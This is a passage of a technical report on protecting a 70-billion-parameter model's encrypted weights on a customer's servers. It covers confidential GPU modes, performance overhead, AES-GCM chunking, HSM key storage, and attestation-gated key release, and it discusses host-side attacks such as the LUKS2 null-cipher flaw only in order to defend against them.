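NVIDIA's documents contradict each other on whether several single-GPU pods can share a server. *Supported Platforms* states that all GPUs must go to one virtual machine even in single-GPU mode. The 1.0.0 release notes apply that condition only to multi-GPU mode, and in August 2025 NVIDIA announced support for several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. The stricter wording is probably a mistake, but a customer who plans to run eight separate pods on an eight-GPU server should get a written answer before buying it.

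Long-running services can also run out of the counter values used to encrypt traffic between guest and GPU. A new key resets the supply, but as of August 2025, NVIDIA could not renew keys in Protected PCIe mode or on the B200. In Protected PCIe mode, an application that runs out of values crashes. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine, so the customer should schedule restarts.

The architecture covers only NVIDIA's GPUs. A customer using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs would need a different design, and would have to ask the manufacturer how the chip isolates its memory and proves what it is running.

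### Which GPUs can hold the model

The GPU needs room for more than the 140 GB of weights. For each conversation it keeps a cache of intermediate results, so that it does not have to process the earlier text again for every new token. In a typical 70-billion-parameter design with 80 layers, each layer stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

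A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes about 2.7 GB.

Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. Confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB, whatever the workload. Loading the weights leaves 43 GB, enough for roughly 15 such conversations at once.

| GPU | Memory | GPUs per copy of the model | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | At least 2, more comfortably 4 | Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs in one pod |
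| H200 | 141 GB | 2 | Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs in one pod |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | Does not fit | Single-GPU only |
| B200 | 183 GB usable | 1 | Single-GPU |
| B300 | 288 GB | 1 | Single-GPU, from version 1.1.0 |

The B300 figure comes from NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for one of its packaged inference services.

The minimum of two GPUs per copy therefore applies to Hopper but not to the larger Blackwell GPUs. On Hopper, a pod that needs a second GPU has to take all eight. It could then run four copies of the model, each on two H200s, but a guest crash would stop all four. On B200s, each copy can have its own pod and GPU, and no data has to cross NVLink. This is the better choice for the example, provided NVIDIA confirms that the pods can share a server. A customer with many long conversations would be better off with B300s, or with one pod that uses all eight B200s.

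The model company could also supply a version with 8 bits per parameter. Its 70 GB of weights would fit on a single H200 with 71 GB to spare. Compression can slightly reduce the quality of the answers, so the company would have to test that version.

### Setting up a node

NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* gives the procedure, which for the example comes down to six steps.

1. **Update the firmware.** In the server's BIOS, turn on virtualisation, the processor's TEE feature and the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory each device can reach. NVIDIA's 2025 notes require GPU firmware 1.8.0 or later on Hopper servers and list 1.2.0 for the B200. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Hopper servers on 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier.
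2. **Remove any NVIDIA driver from the host.** The driver belongs in the guest, and a copy on the host would claim the GPU first.
3. **Label the node** with `nvidia.com/gpu.workload.config=vm-passthrough`. The node can then run only confidential GPU workloads.
4. **Install Kata Containers and the GPU Operator**, NVIDIA's tool for managing GPUs on Kubernetes. The operator attaches each GPU to a placeholder driver, so that the host can hand it to a guest, and turns on confidential mode.
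5. **Check the mode.** The B200 uses `on`. Hopper servers in multi-GPU mode need the label `nvidia.com/cc.mode=ppcie`. Stop all workloads before changing the mode, because the operator resets the GPUs without moving workloads away first.
6. **Request the GPU in the pod's specification.** The runtime class is `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-tdx` on Intel or `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-snp` on AMD. A single-GPU pod asks for one `nvidia.com/pgpu`. NVIDIA's example for a whole server asks for eight, plus four `nvidia.com/nvswitch`.

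NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how to confirm a change of mode by checking that the label `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state` matches `nvidia.com/cc.mode`. This check helps the customer's operators find mistakes, but the model company has to rely on the GPU's own attestation because anyone who administers the cluster can edit a label.

An operations guide from NVIDIA (2025) recommends keeping the driver's persistence mode on in the guest. Without it, the driver shuts down when nothing is using the GPU and loses the session keys, and the GPU must then be reset before it will accept a new session. The guide also recommends OpenSSL 3.5 or later, which encrypts the staging-buffer traffic faster.

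### Slowdown while the model is running

Confidential mode barely affects the GPU's calculations, but it slows commands and data transfers, so the total slowdown depends on how often the processor and GPU exchange them. Three sets of measurements from 2026, all on Intel TDX, give very different results. Schambach and colleagues, who built EnclaveX, tested an H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests done for Mozilla on a rented Google Cloud machine. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200s.

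| Test | GPUs | Model and load | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, batches of 1 to 64 | 35–74% more time between tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion, 10 requests a second | 15% fewer tokens per second, first token 22% later |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion, 5 requests a second | 17% fewer tokens per second, first token 28% later |
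| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, long answers | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues give throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the slower speed. The table instead gives the share of normal throughput that the customer would lose.

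Larger batches reduce the slowdown. In the tests by Schambach and colleagues, the 74% slowdown occurred with small batches and the 35% slowdown with large ones, because a large batch gives the GPU more work for each exchange with the processor. Longer prompts helped in the same way, reducing the added delay before the first token from 38% to 11% as they grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

#### Where the time goes

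Asad and Grunseid traced the delay with a small test program that imitated a language model without any serving software. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The program sent 181 commands to produce each token. When it sent them one by one, each token took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. The extra 12 microseconds per command explains about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added, so something else also slowed the program.

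Recording all the commands in a CUDA graph, which lets the processor start the whole sequence at once, then reduced the slowdown to 4%.

By the same pattern, an 80-layer model would need about 400 commands per token. At 12 microseconds each, they would add almost 5 milliseconds if the GPU had to wait for all of them. A B200 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights at 8 TB a second, so the commands could add more than a quarter to the time per token. Turning on CUDA graphs should remove most of this delay.

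The speed loss depends heavily on the serving software. With a standard version of SGLang, a popular inference server, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 35–39% on a single B200, because confidential mode forced the server to wait for each token before preparing the next step. With patches and full CUDA graphs, the loss was under 1%. Their patched single-GPU setup ran a 72-billion-parameter model, which is close to the example's size but was heavily compressed.

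Using several GPUs adds overhead because NVLink traffic must be encrypted, and larger batches do not necessarily reduce it. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, so short answers to long prompts are slowed more than long answers. Splitting a model over more GPUs than it needs is wasteful. Four B200s ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 94% of the speed of eight, and confidential computing slowed them about half as much.

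#### How much capacity to reserve

These results do not show that Blackwell is twenty times better than Hopper, because the tests used different models, software and loads, and nobody ran the same tuned setup on both generations. The 35–39% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured with standard software overlaps with the H200 results, so better software might have reduced the slowdown on the H200 too. Their employer has an interest in low figures, but their method was sound because they changed only the confidential-computing settings between runs on the same machine.

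Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on a single H100. In their tests, the 30-billion-parameter model reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without it, a difference that a test under light load would not reveal. The customer in the example could start with the same reserve and reduce it if its own tests on a B200 show a slowdown closer to 1%.

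### Loading 140 GB

Loading is a separate cost, which the customer pays each time a pod starts. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB a second from a confidential guest to one B200. At that rate,

140 GB ÷ 10.2 GB/s ≈ 13.7 seconds.

A PCIe 5.0 link can carry about 64 GB a second in theory, so the same copy could take a little over two seconds without confidential mode. The bottleneck is the driver's encryption, which uses only about one processor core per GPU. Adding threads slows the copy further. With 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 GB a second, at which the load would take 26 seconds. Adding GPUs helps because each has its own encrypted session. Eight B200s, each loading an eighth of the model, could finish in under two seconds if the rest of the system kept up.

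The network would probably be the slowest step. Fetching the 140 GB encrypted file over a 25-gigabit network takes at least 45 seconds. The guest must also remove the file's own encryption, which takes about 10 seconds on one core at the 13.9 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for AES. If the server fetches, decrypts and copies the file in overlapping chunks, the network determines the total time and confidential mode adds little to it. The guest also never needs to hold all 140 GB in memory.

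Loading significantly slows a service that keeps swapping models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had one H100 take turns serving several models. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because every swap required another encrypted load. The customer in the example has one model and can leave it in GPU memory, so it needs an encrypted load only at restarts.

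## Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a hardware module

Before shipping anything, the model company has to encrypt the 140 GB of weights and decide where to keep the key. Protecting the data key with a wrapping key in the HSM is called envelope encryption, and the company sets it up in four steps:

1. On a machine it trusts, the company generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the weights with the data key.
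3. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the result, called the wrapped key.
4. It erases its unencrypted copy of the data key and stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights.

The wrapped key can stay in the customer's storage because only the HSM can decrypt it. If the company replaces the wrapping key, it has to re-encrypt only the 32-byte key instead of 140 GB of weights.

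The company could encrypt each customer's copy of the weights with a different data key, which would let it cut off one customer without affecting the others. Separate keys would not limit the damage from a leaked key, because every copy decrypts to the same weights.

### Splitting 140 GB into chunks

AES-GCM is a common way to encrypt data so that any later change is detectable. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, sets out the US standard for it. The method takes a key K and a nonce N, a number that must never repeat under the same key. For each 16-byte block of data P, it encrypts the nonce and a counter i with AES and combines the output with the data:

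Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, N ‖ i),

where C is the ciphertext and ⊕ flips each bit of P wherever the AES output has a 1. It then computes a tag, usually 16 bytes long, from the whole ciphertext. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two differ. Without the tag, anyone who flipped a bit of the ciphertext would flip the same bit of the weights.

The counter has only 32 bits, so one operation can encrypt at most 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB or about 68.7 GB. The weights would need at least three operations. Much smaller chunks are better, because the guest cannot trust any of a chunk until it has read all of it and checked the tag. With chunks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes), the guest can check one and send it to the GPU while the next is arriving:

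140,000,000,000 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 33,378.6,

which makes 33,379 chunks, the last one partly full. Each needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag:

33,379 × 28 bytes = 934,612 bytes.

The overhead is less than 1 MB, or about 0.0007% of the file.

#### Choosing nonces

The chunk's number can serve as its nonce. The guest can then get each nonce by counting chunks, so the file needs to store only the tags with the encrypted data, and these take up 534,064 bytes. Random nonces would also be safe. *DNDK-GCM* (Gueron, 2026), a draft internet standard, puts the chance of a repeat among Q random nonces at no more than Q²/2⁹⁷. For 33,379 chunks, that is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far below the 2⁻³² that the US standard permits.

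Reusing the data key for a new version of the weights would be a serious mistake. If the numbering started again from zero, every nonce would repeat, and the AES output would cancel out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′.

If two versions of the weights were encrypted with the same key and nonce, the customer's administrators, who hold both ciphertexts, could see which bits of which weights had changed. They could probably also work out a secret value that would let them forge authentication tags. Dworkin calls unique nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". The model company should generate a new data key for each version, and another if an encryption job crashes halfway, since starting over takes only seconds of processor time.

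#### Detecting missing and reordered chunks

A valid tag shows that a chunk is genuine but not that it is in the right place. AES-GCM can also compute the tag over data that it does not encrypt, so for each chunk the company includes the model version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks, 33,379.

If the host swaps chunks 5 and 7, the guest uses the number 5 to check a tag that the company made with the number 7, so the check fails. If the host delivers only the first 30,000 chunks, each passes its check, but the count is 3,379 short of the authenticated total, so the guest does not start.

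The host could still supply an entire older version together with that version's wrapped key. To prevent this, the configuration that the broker approves should name the version to load.

NIST is revising the standard but had not yet drafted the new text when it asked for comments in June 2026. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announces an end to tags shorter than 96 bits, which does not affect the 128-bit tags used here. It also proposes a variant with 256-bit blocks and higher data limits.

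### Where to put the encrypted weights

The model company can deliver the ciphertext as a container image, a disk volume or ordinary files.

Red Hat favours encrypted container images, which it is exploring with the open-source project Tinfoil (*Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, 2025). Companies already have registries and signing tools for images. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also lists encrypted model layers. However, a guest that unpacks the image into a file system in its own memory needs 140 GB for the files alone, and eight such pods on one server would need 1.12 TB. The guest can instead unpack the image onto a temporary disk. Bombo's *Trust No One* presents a design for Confidential Containers in which the host supplies an empty disk and the guest encrypts and formats it.

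With an encrypted volume, the guest's kernel decrypts the files, so the inference server can read them as usual. The usual disk cipher, AES-XTS, produces ciphertext the same size as the data, which leaves no room for authentication tags. The host can therefore corrupt blocks without the guest detecting it, unless another layer checks them. NVIDIA describes a guest component that manages encrypted persistent storage, but NVIDIA's list of supported features includes only temporary storage.

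| Format | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted container image | Works with existing registries and signing tools | Needs a lot of guest memory or an encrypted temporary disk |
| Encrypted volume | The inference server needs no changes | Does not normally detect altered data, and the guest must check the disk's header |
| Encrypted files in object storage | The guest can decrypt small chunks and pass them straight to the GPU | Someone must write and audit a loader |

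Encrypted files suit the example best. The customer can put the ciphertext on any storage, including a fast disk in each server, and all eight pods on a server can read the same copy. The loader runs inside the guest, which makes it part of the trusted computing base, so the model company would be wise to build it on an established encryption library.

### A disk that only looks encrypted

Encrypted volumes on Linux usually use LUKS2, a format designed to protect disks in PCs and servers that are switched off. A LUKS2 disk starts with a header that specifies the cipher and contains the disk's key, encrypted with a passphrase. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a hostile host can edit this header to make a guest write its secrets unencrypted.

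LUKS2 accepts a "null" cipher, which returns data unchanged. The host can name this cipher in the disk's header, and the guest will then open the disk without an error, read whatever the host has put there and save data unencrypted. Before version 2.8.1 of cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens these disks, the host could also apply the null cipher to the disk's key, so that any passphrase would open the disk.

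Version 2.8.1 only partly fixes the vulnerability. It rejects a null cipher for the key if the passphrase is not empty, but still allows one for the data. The attacker now needs a header from a disk that the guest formatted with its real passphrase, but a host that stores the guest's disks can copy such a header.

Changing the cipher's name puts at risk any data the guest writes afterwards, such as a cached copy of the decrypted weights or a log of prompts. Weights already on the disk stay encrypted, because the guest would read the ciphertext as if it were data. An earlier LUKS2 flaw, CVE-2021-4122, was worse because attackers could abuse an automatic recovery process to decrypt the whole disk.

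Trail of Bits found the null-cipher problem in eight confidential computing systems in October 2025 and had no sign that anyone had exploited it. Seven had fixes by 30 October: Constellation, dstack, Cosmian VM, Oasis ROFL, Secret Network, Fortanix Salmiac and Flashbots' tdx-init. The developers of the eighth, Confidential Containers, replied that the affected code was not in production use and that they would consider the advice as they finished it.

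A safe guest first copies the header into its protected memory so that the host cannot change it after the check. Flashbots and Fortanix then verify a keyed checksum of the entire header, as Trail of Bits recommends. The other five projects check the cipher and other settings individually. A guest can also include the header in its attestation evidence and let the broker decide whether to accept it. In every case, the broker should reject the unpatched versions, because the host could otherwise start an old guest and attack it.

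A loader for encrypted files could have the same weakness if it read the cipher name from the file. It should accept only AES-256-GCM.

### Why a Kubernetes Secret is the wrong place for the key

Kubernetes can encrypt the Secrets in its database, etcd, with a key held in an HSM. The API server encrypts each Secret through a plugin before storing it and decrypts it when a client requests it. Someone who steals a backup of the database gets only ciphertext, but an administrator with permission to read the Secret receives it decrypted, and the customer's administrators can give themselves that permission.

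They may also be able to use the HSM directly. *Configure the KSM Plugin Configuration File*, from the HSM manufacturer Utimaco, puts the HSM's address and the user's PIN in a text file for the plugin. An installation guide for OpenBao, an open-source vault for passwords and keys, stores the HSM's PIN in a Kubernetes Secret. Storing the PIN in either place may be acceptable on a cluster whose administrators the model company trusts, but not on the customer's cluster.

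Confidential Containers offers sealed secrets as a replacement for ordinary Kubernetes Secrets. A sealed secret looks like any other Secret to the control plane, but it contains either a pointer to a key held by the broker or a wrapped key that a key management service can unwrap. The guest obtains the real value after attestation. According to NVIDIA, environment variables and configuration settings from Kubernetes can be manipulated unless they are sealed this way.

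### Connecting the broker to an HSM

Trustee, the key broker of the Confidential Containers project, by default stores each key as a file on the broker's local disk rather than in an HSM, according to the project's *Resource Backends*. NVIDIA leaves the key vault out of its open-source stack because it requires a hardware-backed product. According to NVIDIA's configuration template, the general release also does not cover external key management or running several brokers for redundancy, so whoever runs the broker has to add both.

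Trustee can reach an HSM through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface that most HSMs support. It stores the data key in the HSM as a generic secret and reads it out when a guest needs it, rather than performing envelope encryption through this interface. Anyone with the PIN and network access to the device can therefore extract every key that Trustee has stored there.

Trustee can also fetch keys from OpenBao or a similar product, HashiCorp Vault. Either vault encrypts its contents under a root key, which an HSM can protect, but it normally needs the HSM only to unlock itself at start-up. It then keeps what it needs to decrypt its contents in memory, so an attacker who takes over the running vault does not need the HSM. Trustee's connection to these vaults also supports only token logins and the older version of their key store.

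The model company would need a plugin to keep the wrapping key inside the HSM and have the device unwrap each data key on request. Confidential Containers allows plugins that forward requests to an external key management service. The broker would still hold the data key briefly, but the company can run the broker in a TEE. Similarly, Red Hat reports that Enkrypt AI ran its key manager in a confidential container so that the cloud's administrators could not extract the keys.

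### Cloud services that check attestation themselves

Some cloud key services can check attestation as part of a key request, which brings them close to the kind of HSM that ANSSI could not find in October 2025.

With Amazon's key management service, AWS KMS, a guest sends the wrapped data key and a signed attestation document that contains the guest's public key. The wrapping key never leaves KMS, which checks the document against the conditions in that key's policy. If the document meets them, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the guest's public key, so that only the guest can read it.

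The default policy undermines this because it gives the account that owns the key full access and lets administrators authorise decryption without attestation. The model company has to remove that permission.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, works differently. Microsoft's attestation service gives the guest a signed token that describes the guest and includes its public key. According to Microsoft, the key in the HSM must be marked as exportable, and the guest receives it encrypted with that public key. A wrapping key used this way would leave the HSM, and someone who broke into one guest could decrypt every data key wrapped with it. Each model should therefore have its own exportable key.

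Microsoft's sample policy requires a genuine AMD SEV-SNP processor and a compliant Azure virtual machine, but sets no requirements for the software running inside the machine. A separate access rule limits requests to one machine's cloud identity. A model company that copied the example would also need to add the approved software measurements.

In Google Cloud's Confidential Space, the workload exchanges an attestation token for a temporary access credential. Google's key service then handles a request made with that credential like one from any other authorised client.

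| Connection | What checks attestation | What comes out of the HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee, default settings | Trustee | Nothing, because there is no HSM |
| Trustee with PKCS#11 | Trustee | The data key, unencrypted, to the broker |
| Trustee with Vault or OpenBao | Trustee | The vault's root key, at start-up |
| Trustee with an unwrapping plugin | Trustee | The data key, to the broker |
| AWS KMS | AWS KMS | The data key, encrypted for the attested machine |
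| Azure secure key release | Microsoft's attestation service and the key's policy | The HSM's own key, encrypted for the attested guest |
| Google Cloud | Google's attestation and access services | The data key, to the holder of a temporary credential |

None of the three cloud services directly fits the example, in which the model runs on the customer's servers. AWS KMS accepts evidence only from Amazon's Nitro systems, and Microsoft's example policy checks for an Azure machine. The model company still needs a broker that can verify evidence from the customer's servers and their NVIDIA GPUs.

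The model company could use a cloud service to protect the broker. AWS introduced attestation for its ordinary virtual machines in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The company could build a machine image for the broker, record its measurements and let AWS KMS unwrap data keys only for a machine with matching measurements. An employee who stole the broker's login details could not then unwrap a key from a laptop. However, the company would also have to trust Amazon. A company unwilling to do that should buy its own HSM and put it in a building it controls.

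### Certification and shared control

Many key services use Level 3 of the four FIPS 140-3 levels, which requires a device to erase its keys if someone opens its casing and to identify each operator individually. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes one such service, with three HSM instances in separate racks. For software that already uses PKCS#11, such as Trustee, Microsoft also rents clusters of Level 3 HSMs, each reserved for one customer.

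A buyer should ask for a 140-3 certificate because NIST had scheduled the remaining 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list in September 2026. The certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware, but not the broker or the rules for releasing keys. The software that encrypts the weights needs its own validation if a contract requires it. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Managed HSM keys with key attestation* explains how a customer of that service can get cryptographic proof that a particular key is inside a certified device.

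A certified HSM will still obey a dishonest administrator who has the right credentials. Many HSMs can therefore require several people to approve sensitive operations. One common technique, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a secret s in a random curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x².

Each of five employees receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal s. The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, so two employees who combine their points cannot rule out any possible value of s.

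The company cannot ask three people to approve every request for the data key, because Kubernetes may replace a failed pod at any hour. It should instead require joint approval to export or restore the wrapping key, and to change the release policy or the list of approved measurements. The release policy matters as much as the key. Microsoft's example does not mark the policy as immutable, so one administrator with enough permissions could presumably weaken it and then request the key in the normal way.

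### Who should host the broker

Trustee usually runs on behalf of the owner of the workload or data and communicates with the guests remotely, according to Confidential Containers' *Trustee*. Two NVIDIA documents divide responsibilities slightly differently. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* makes the software provider and the key-release authority responsible for the HSM settings. *Conclusion* gives the model provider control of both the encrypted model and its keys. The two are consistent if the model provider acts as the key-release authority or appoints it.

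The broker and the HSM belong outside the customer's cluster because the customer's administrators must not control the broker. Installing Trustee in the cluster is easier, and its Kubernetes operator can copy keys into it from ordinary Secrets, but the customer's administrators could read those Secrets. With a remote broker, an outage at the model company can prevent the customer's pods from starting.

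For customers that do not allow any outside connection, the model company could supply a broker that runs in a TEE on the premises, along with an HSM that only the company's staff can administer. This arrangement is weaker because the server running the broker, unlike the HSM, is not built to resist physical tampering.

### After the key has been released

Once the broker has released the data key, both the key and the weights are unencrypted inside the TEE. The HSM can refuse the next request, but it cannot take back the key or affect a model that is already running. Its log records that it unwrapped the key but doesn't show what the guest did with it.

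In the example, leaking the data key is as bad as leaking the weights, because the customer already has the ciphertext. Copying 140 GB out of the guest over a one-gigabit connection takes about 19 minutes and might attract attention, but the 32-byte key fits in a single web request. The loader should overwrite the key as soon as the weights are in GPU memory, and a restarted pod can request it from the broker again.

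Microsoft is building small HSMs into individual Azure servers and says they protect keys while workloads are using them. Such a chip could keep the data key out of the guest's memory, but the decrypted weights would still be there, and an attacker inside the guest could copy them without the key.

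## Releasing the key to a workload that has proved what it is

When the inference server's pod starts, its guest can fetch the encrypted weights but cannot decrypt them, so it asks the model company's broker for the data key. The broker, which runs in another building, must determine whether the request comes from the approved software on protected hardware or from an administrator's imitation of it.

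The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes three main roles in remote attestation. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* lists the five components that support this model in Confidential Containers. Two run inside the guest, and the other three make up Trustee, the project's key broker.

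| Component | Where it runs | Role | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation Agent | Guest | Attester | Collects signed evidence from the processor and GPU |
| Confidential Data Hub | Guest | Attester | Requests keys and decrypts them on arrival |
| Key Broker Service | Trustee | Relying party | Issues the challenge and decides whether to release the key |
| Attestation Service | Trustee | Verifier | Checks signatures and compares measurements |
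| Reference Value Provider Service | Trustee | Supplies the verifier | Stores the approved measurements |

The hardware maker is the endorser, because its certificates vouch for the keys that sign the evidence.

### From pod start to decrypted weights

The *KBS Attestation Protocol* defines the messages between the guest and the Key Broker Service. In the example, the exchange goes as follows:

1. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a server, and Kata Containers starts it in a confidential virtual machine. The loader asks the Confidential Data Hub for the data key by its path, for example `model-70b/data-key/v3`.
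2. The Attestation Agent contacts the Key Broker Service and states which kind of TEE it is running in, `snp` or `tdx`.
3. The Key Broker Service replies with a challenge, a random number chosen for this session, and a session cookie.
4. The agent generates a temporary key pair in the guest's protected memory and obtains a signed report from the GPU. It then requests a report from the processor, filling the report's free field with a hash that covers the challenge, the new public key and the GPU's report.
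5. The agent sends both reports and the public key to the Key Broker Service, which forwards the evidence to the Attestation Service.
6. The Attestation Service follows each report's signature through a chain of certificates to AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. It compares the measurements with the reference values and issues a signed token containing a verdict on each device.
7. The guest requests the data key, and the Key Broker Service applies the model company's release policy to the token and the key's path.
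8. If the policy allows the release, the Key Broker Service obtains the data key, which the HSM has unwrapped. It encrypts the data key with a fresh symmetric key, encrypts that symmetric key with the guest's public key, and sends both.
9. The guest recovers the data key with its private key. The loader decrypts the weights chunk by chunk and passes them to the GPU.

The messages travel over HTTPS, which lets the guest verify the broker's identity. The HTTPS connection might end at a proxy outside the guest, so the broker also encrypts its reply, which only the attested guest has the private key to decrypt. The protocol does not specify how to configure the guest to trust a particular broker, but the model company can put the broker's certificate in the initdata, the pod's measured configuration.

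When a request fails, the customer's operators can use the error code to find the cause. A 401 means the guest has not completed attestation, a 403 means it has but the policy does not allow it to have this key, and a 404 means the key does not exist.

A guest can use its token for further requests without attesting again. The protocol's sample token is valid for eight hours. If the model company withdrew its approval of a firmware version at noon, a guest that had passed attestation at nine that morning could keep using its token until five. A thief could not read a key obtained with a stolen token, because the broker encrypts the key to the public key named in the token. The server in the example needs its data key only when it starts, so the company can limit tokens to a few minutes.

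#### Keeping the data key from the broker

In this exchange, the broker briefly holds the data key unencrypted. C8s, designed by Asad and colleagues, avoids this with a separate key deposit service run by the owner of the secret. The broker checks the guest and forwards its attestation report and public key to this service. The deposit service verifies the attestation again, encrypts the secret to the guest's public key and returns the ciphertext. The broker passes on the ciphertext but can't read it.

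The model company could run such a service beside its HSM. An attacker who took over the broker could then block keys but not redirect them, as long as the deposit service checked the measurements as well as the hardware signatures. Many cloud key services can release a key to an authenticated client but cannot encrypt it to a public key the client chooses. For these, C8s falls back to passing the key unencrypted through the broker's own TEE.

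### Tying a generic guest to one model server

Confidential Containers can use the same guest image for many pods, so a matching launch measurement proves little about the workload. The customer could start the approved guest and run its own container inside it. The evidence therefore also has to identify the guest's configuration and, through it, the container.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a security processor builds up the launch digest as the hypervisor hands over each page of the guest's initial memory. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the calculation in simplified form:

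new digest = Hash(old digest ‖ page ‖ page metadata).

Changing any page, or the order of the pages, changes the final digest. Intel's TDX divides the measurement between several registers. The MRTD register covers the guest's firmware, and the run-time registers cover what loads after it, including the kernel. The root file system may be too large to load and measure in full at start-up. Yang and colleagues' dstack-capsule solves this with dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over every block of the disk. The hardware measures only the hash at the top of the tree, and the kernel checks each block against the tree.

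The pod's own settings are in the initdata file. Under the *Initdata Specification*, the host passes this file to the guest and puts the file's digest in a field of the hardware report. The field is the 32-byte HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP and the 48-byte MRCONFIGID on TDX.

Although the host that fills in this field is untrusted, its tampering can be detected. If the host changes the file but not the digest, the guest computes the digest itself, finds a mismatch and can refuse to continue. If the host changes both, the guest starts, but the report contains a digest that the model company never approved, so the broker withholds the key. The file must not contain secrets, because the host can read it.

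| What the evidence covers | In a SEV-SNP report | In a TDX report |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's security firmware | Version numbers | Version numbers and a digest of the TDX module |
| Guest firmware | Launch digest | MRTD |
| Guest kernel and start-up files | Launch digest | Run-time registers |
| Agent policy and broker address | HOSTDATA | MRCONFIGID |
| Container image | Indirectly, through HOSTDATA | Indirectly, through MRCONFIGID |
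| Challenge, guest's public key, GPU report | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA |

SHA-256 produces 32 bytes and SHA-384 produces 48, so each exactly fits one of the configuration fields. The specification allows other combinations by cutting the digest short or padding it with zeros. The digest covers the file's exact bytes, so the same settings have different digests in the text formats JSON and TOML. In a bug report for OpenShift, Red Hat traced failed initdata checks to instructions that mixed the two hash functions and referred to registers that the servers did not have.

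The launch measurement does not cover the container image, so the initdata has to contain either the image's digest or the public key of a trusted signer. C8s also offers image encryption, which keeps the image's contents secret but does not prove to a verifier which image is running.

An approved image can still be dangerous if someone starts it with the wrong options. For example, an inference server might have a setting that writes every prompt to a log or loads an extension from a shared disk. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a later version of C8s, which therefore withholds the key from a pod that runs the approved image with different arguments. In Confidential Containers, the agent policy has to enforce the approved arguments.

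### A release policy for the example

Trustee splits the decision between two sets of rules. The attestation policy compares the evidence with the reference values and gives each device a status, which is "affirming" if all is well. The resource policy then decides whether a guest with that status may have a particular key. Taken together, the model company's rules could require all of the following before releasing the data key for version 3 of the weights:

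- Fresh challenge: the processor's report covers the random number that the broker issued for this session.
- Genuine processor: the report's signature leads back to AMD or Intel through certificates that are neither expired nor revoked.
- Minimum firmware: the processor's security version is at or above the company's minimum, and the manufacturer does not list it as out of date.
- Debugging off: the guest is not in debug mode, which on TDX would let the host read its private memory.
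- Approved guest: the launch measurements match a guest image on the company's list.
- Approved configuration: HOSTDATA or MRCONFIGID matches the initdata that contains the approved agent policy, container image and arguments.
- GPU in confidential mode: a report that NVIDIA's certificates support shows approved firmware with confidential mode on and debugging off, and the processor's report covers its hash.
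- Right key: the path belongs to version 3 and to this customer, so that an approved guest for one model cannot collect the key to another.

Each of the following attempts fails at a different point:

| Attempt | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Altered guest image | Approved guest |
| Altered container image, with the initdata edited to permit it | Approved configuration |
| Approved software on old processor firmware | Minimum firmware |
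| Genuine report recorded the day before | Fresh challenge |

If the customer's administrator alters the container image but not the initdata, the broker would not detect the change. However, the guest rejects the image, so the altered server never runs and cannot request the key.

When a processor runs old firmware, every signature is still valid and every software measurement still matches, so only the version number shows that the processor may have a known flaw. Confidential Containers requires SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 or later, but that is the minimum for producing the current report format. The model company has to raise its own minimum whenever AMD fixes a serious vulnerability.

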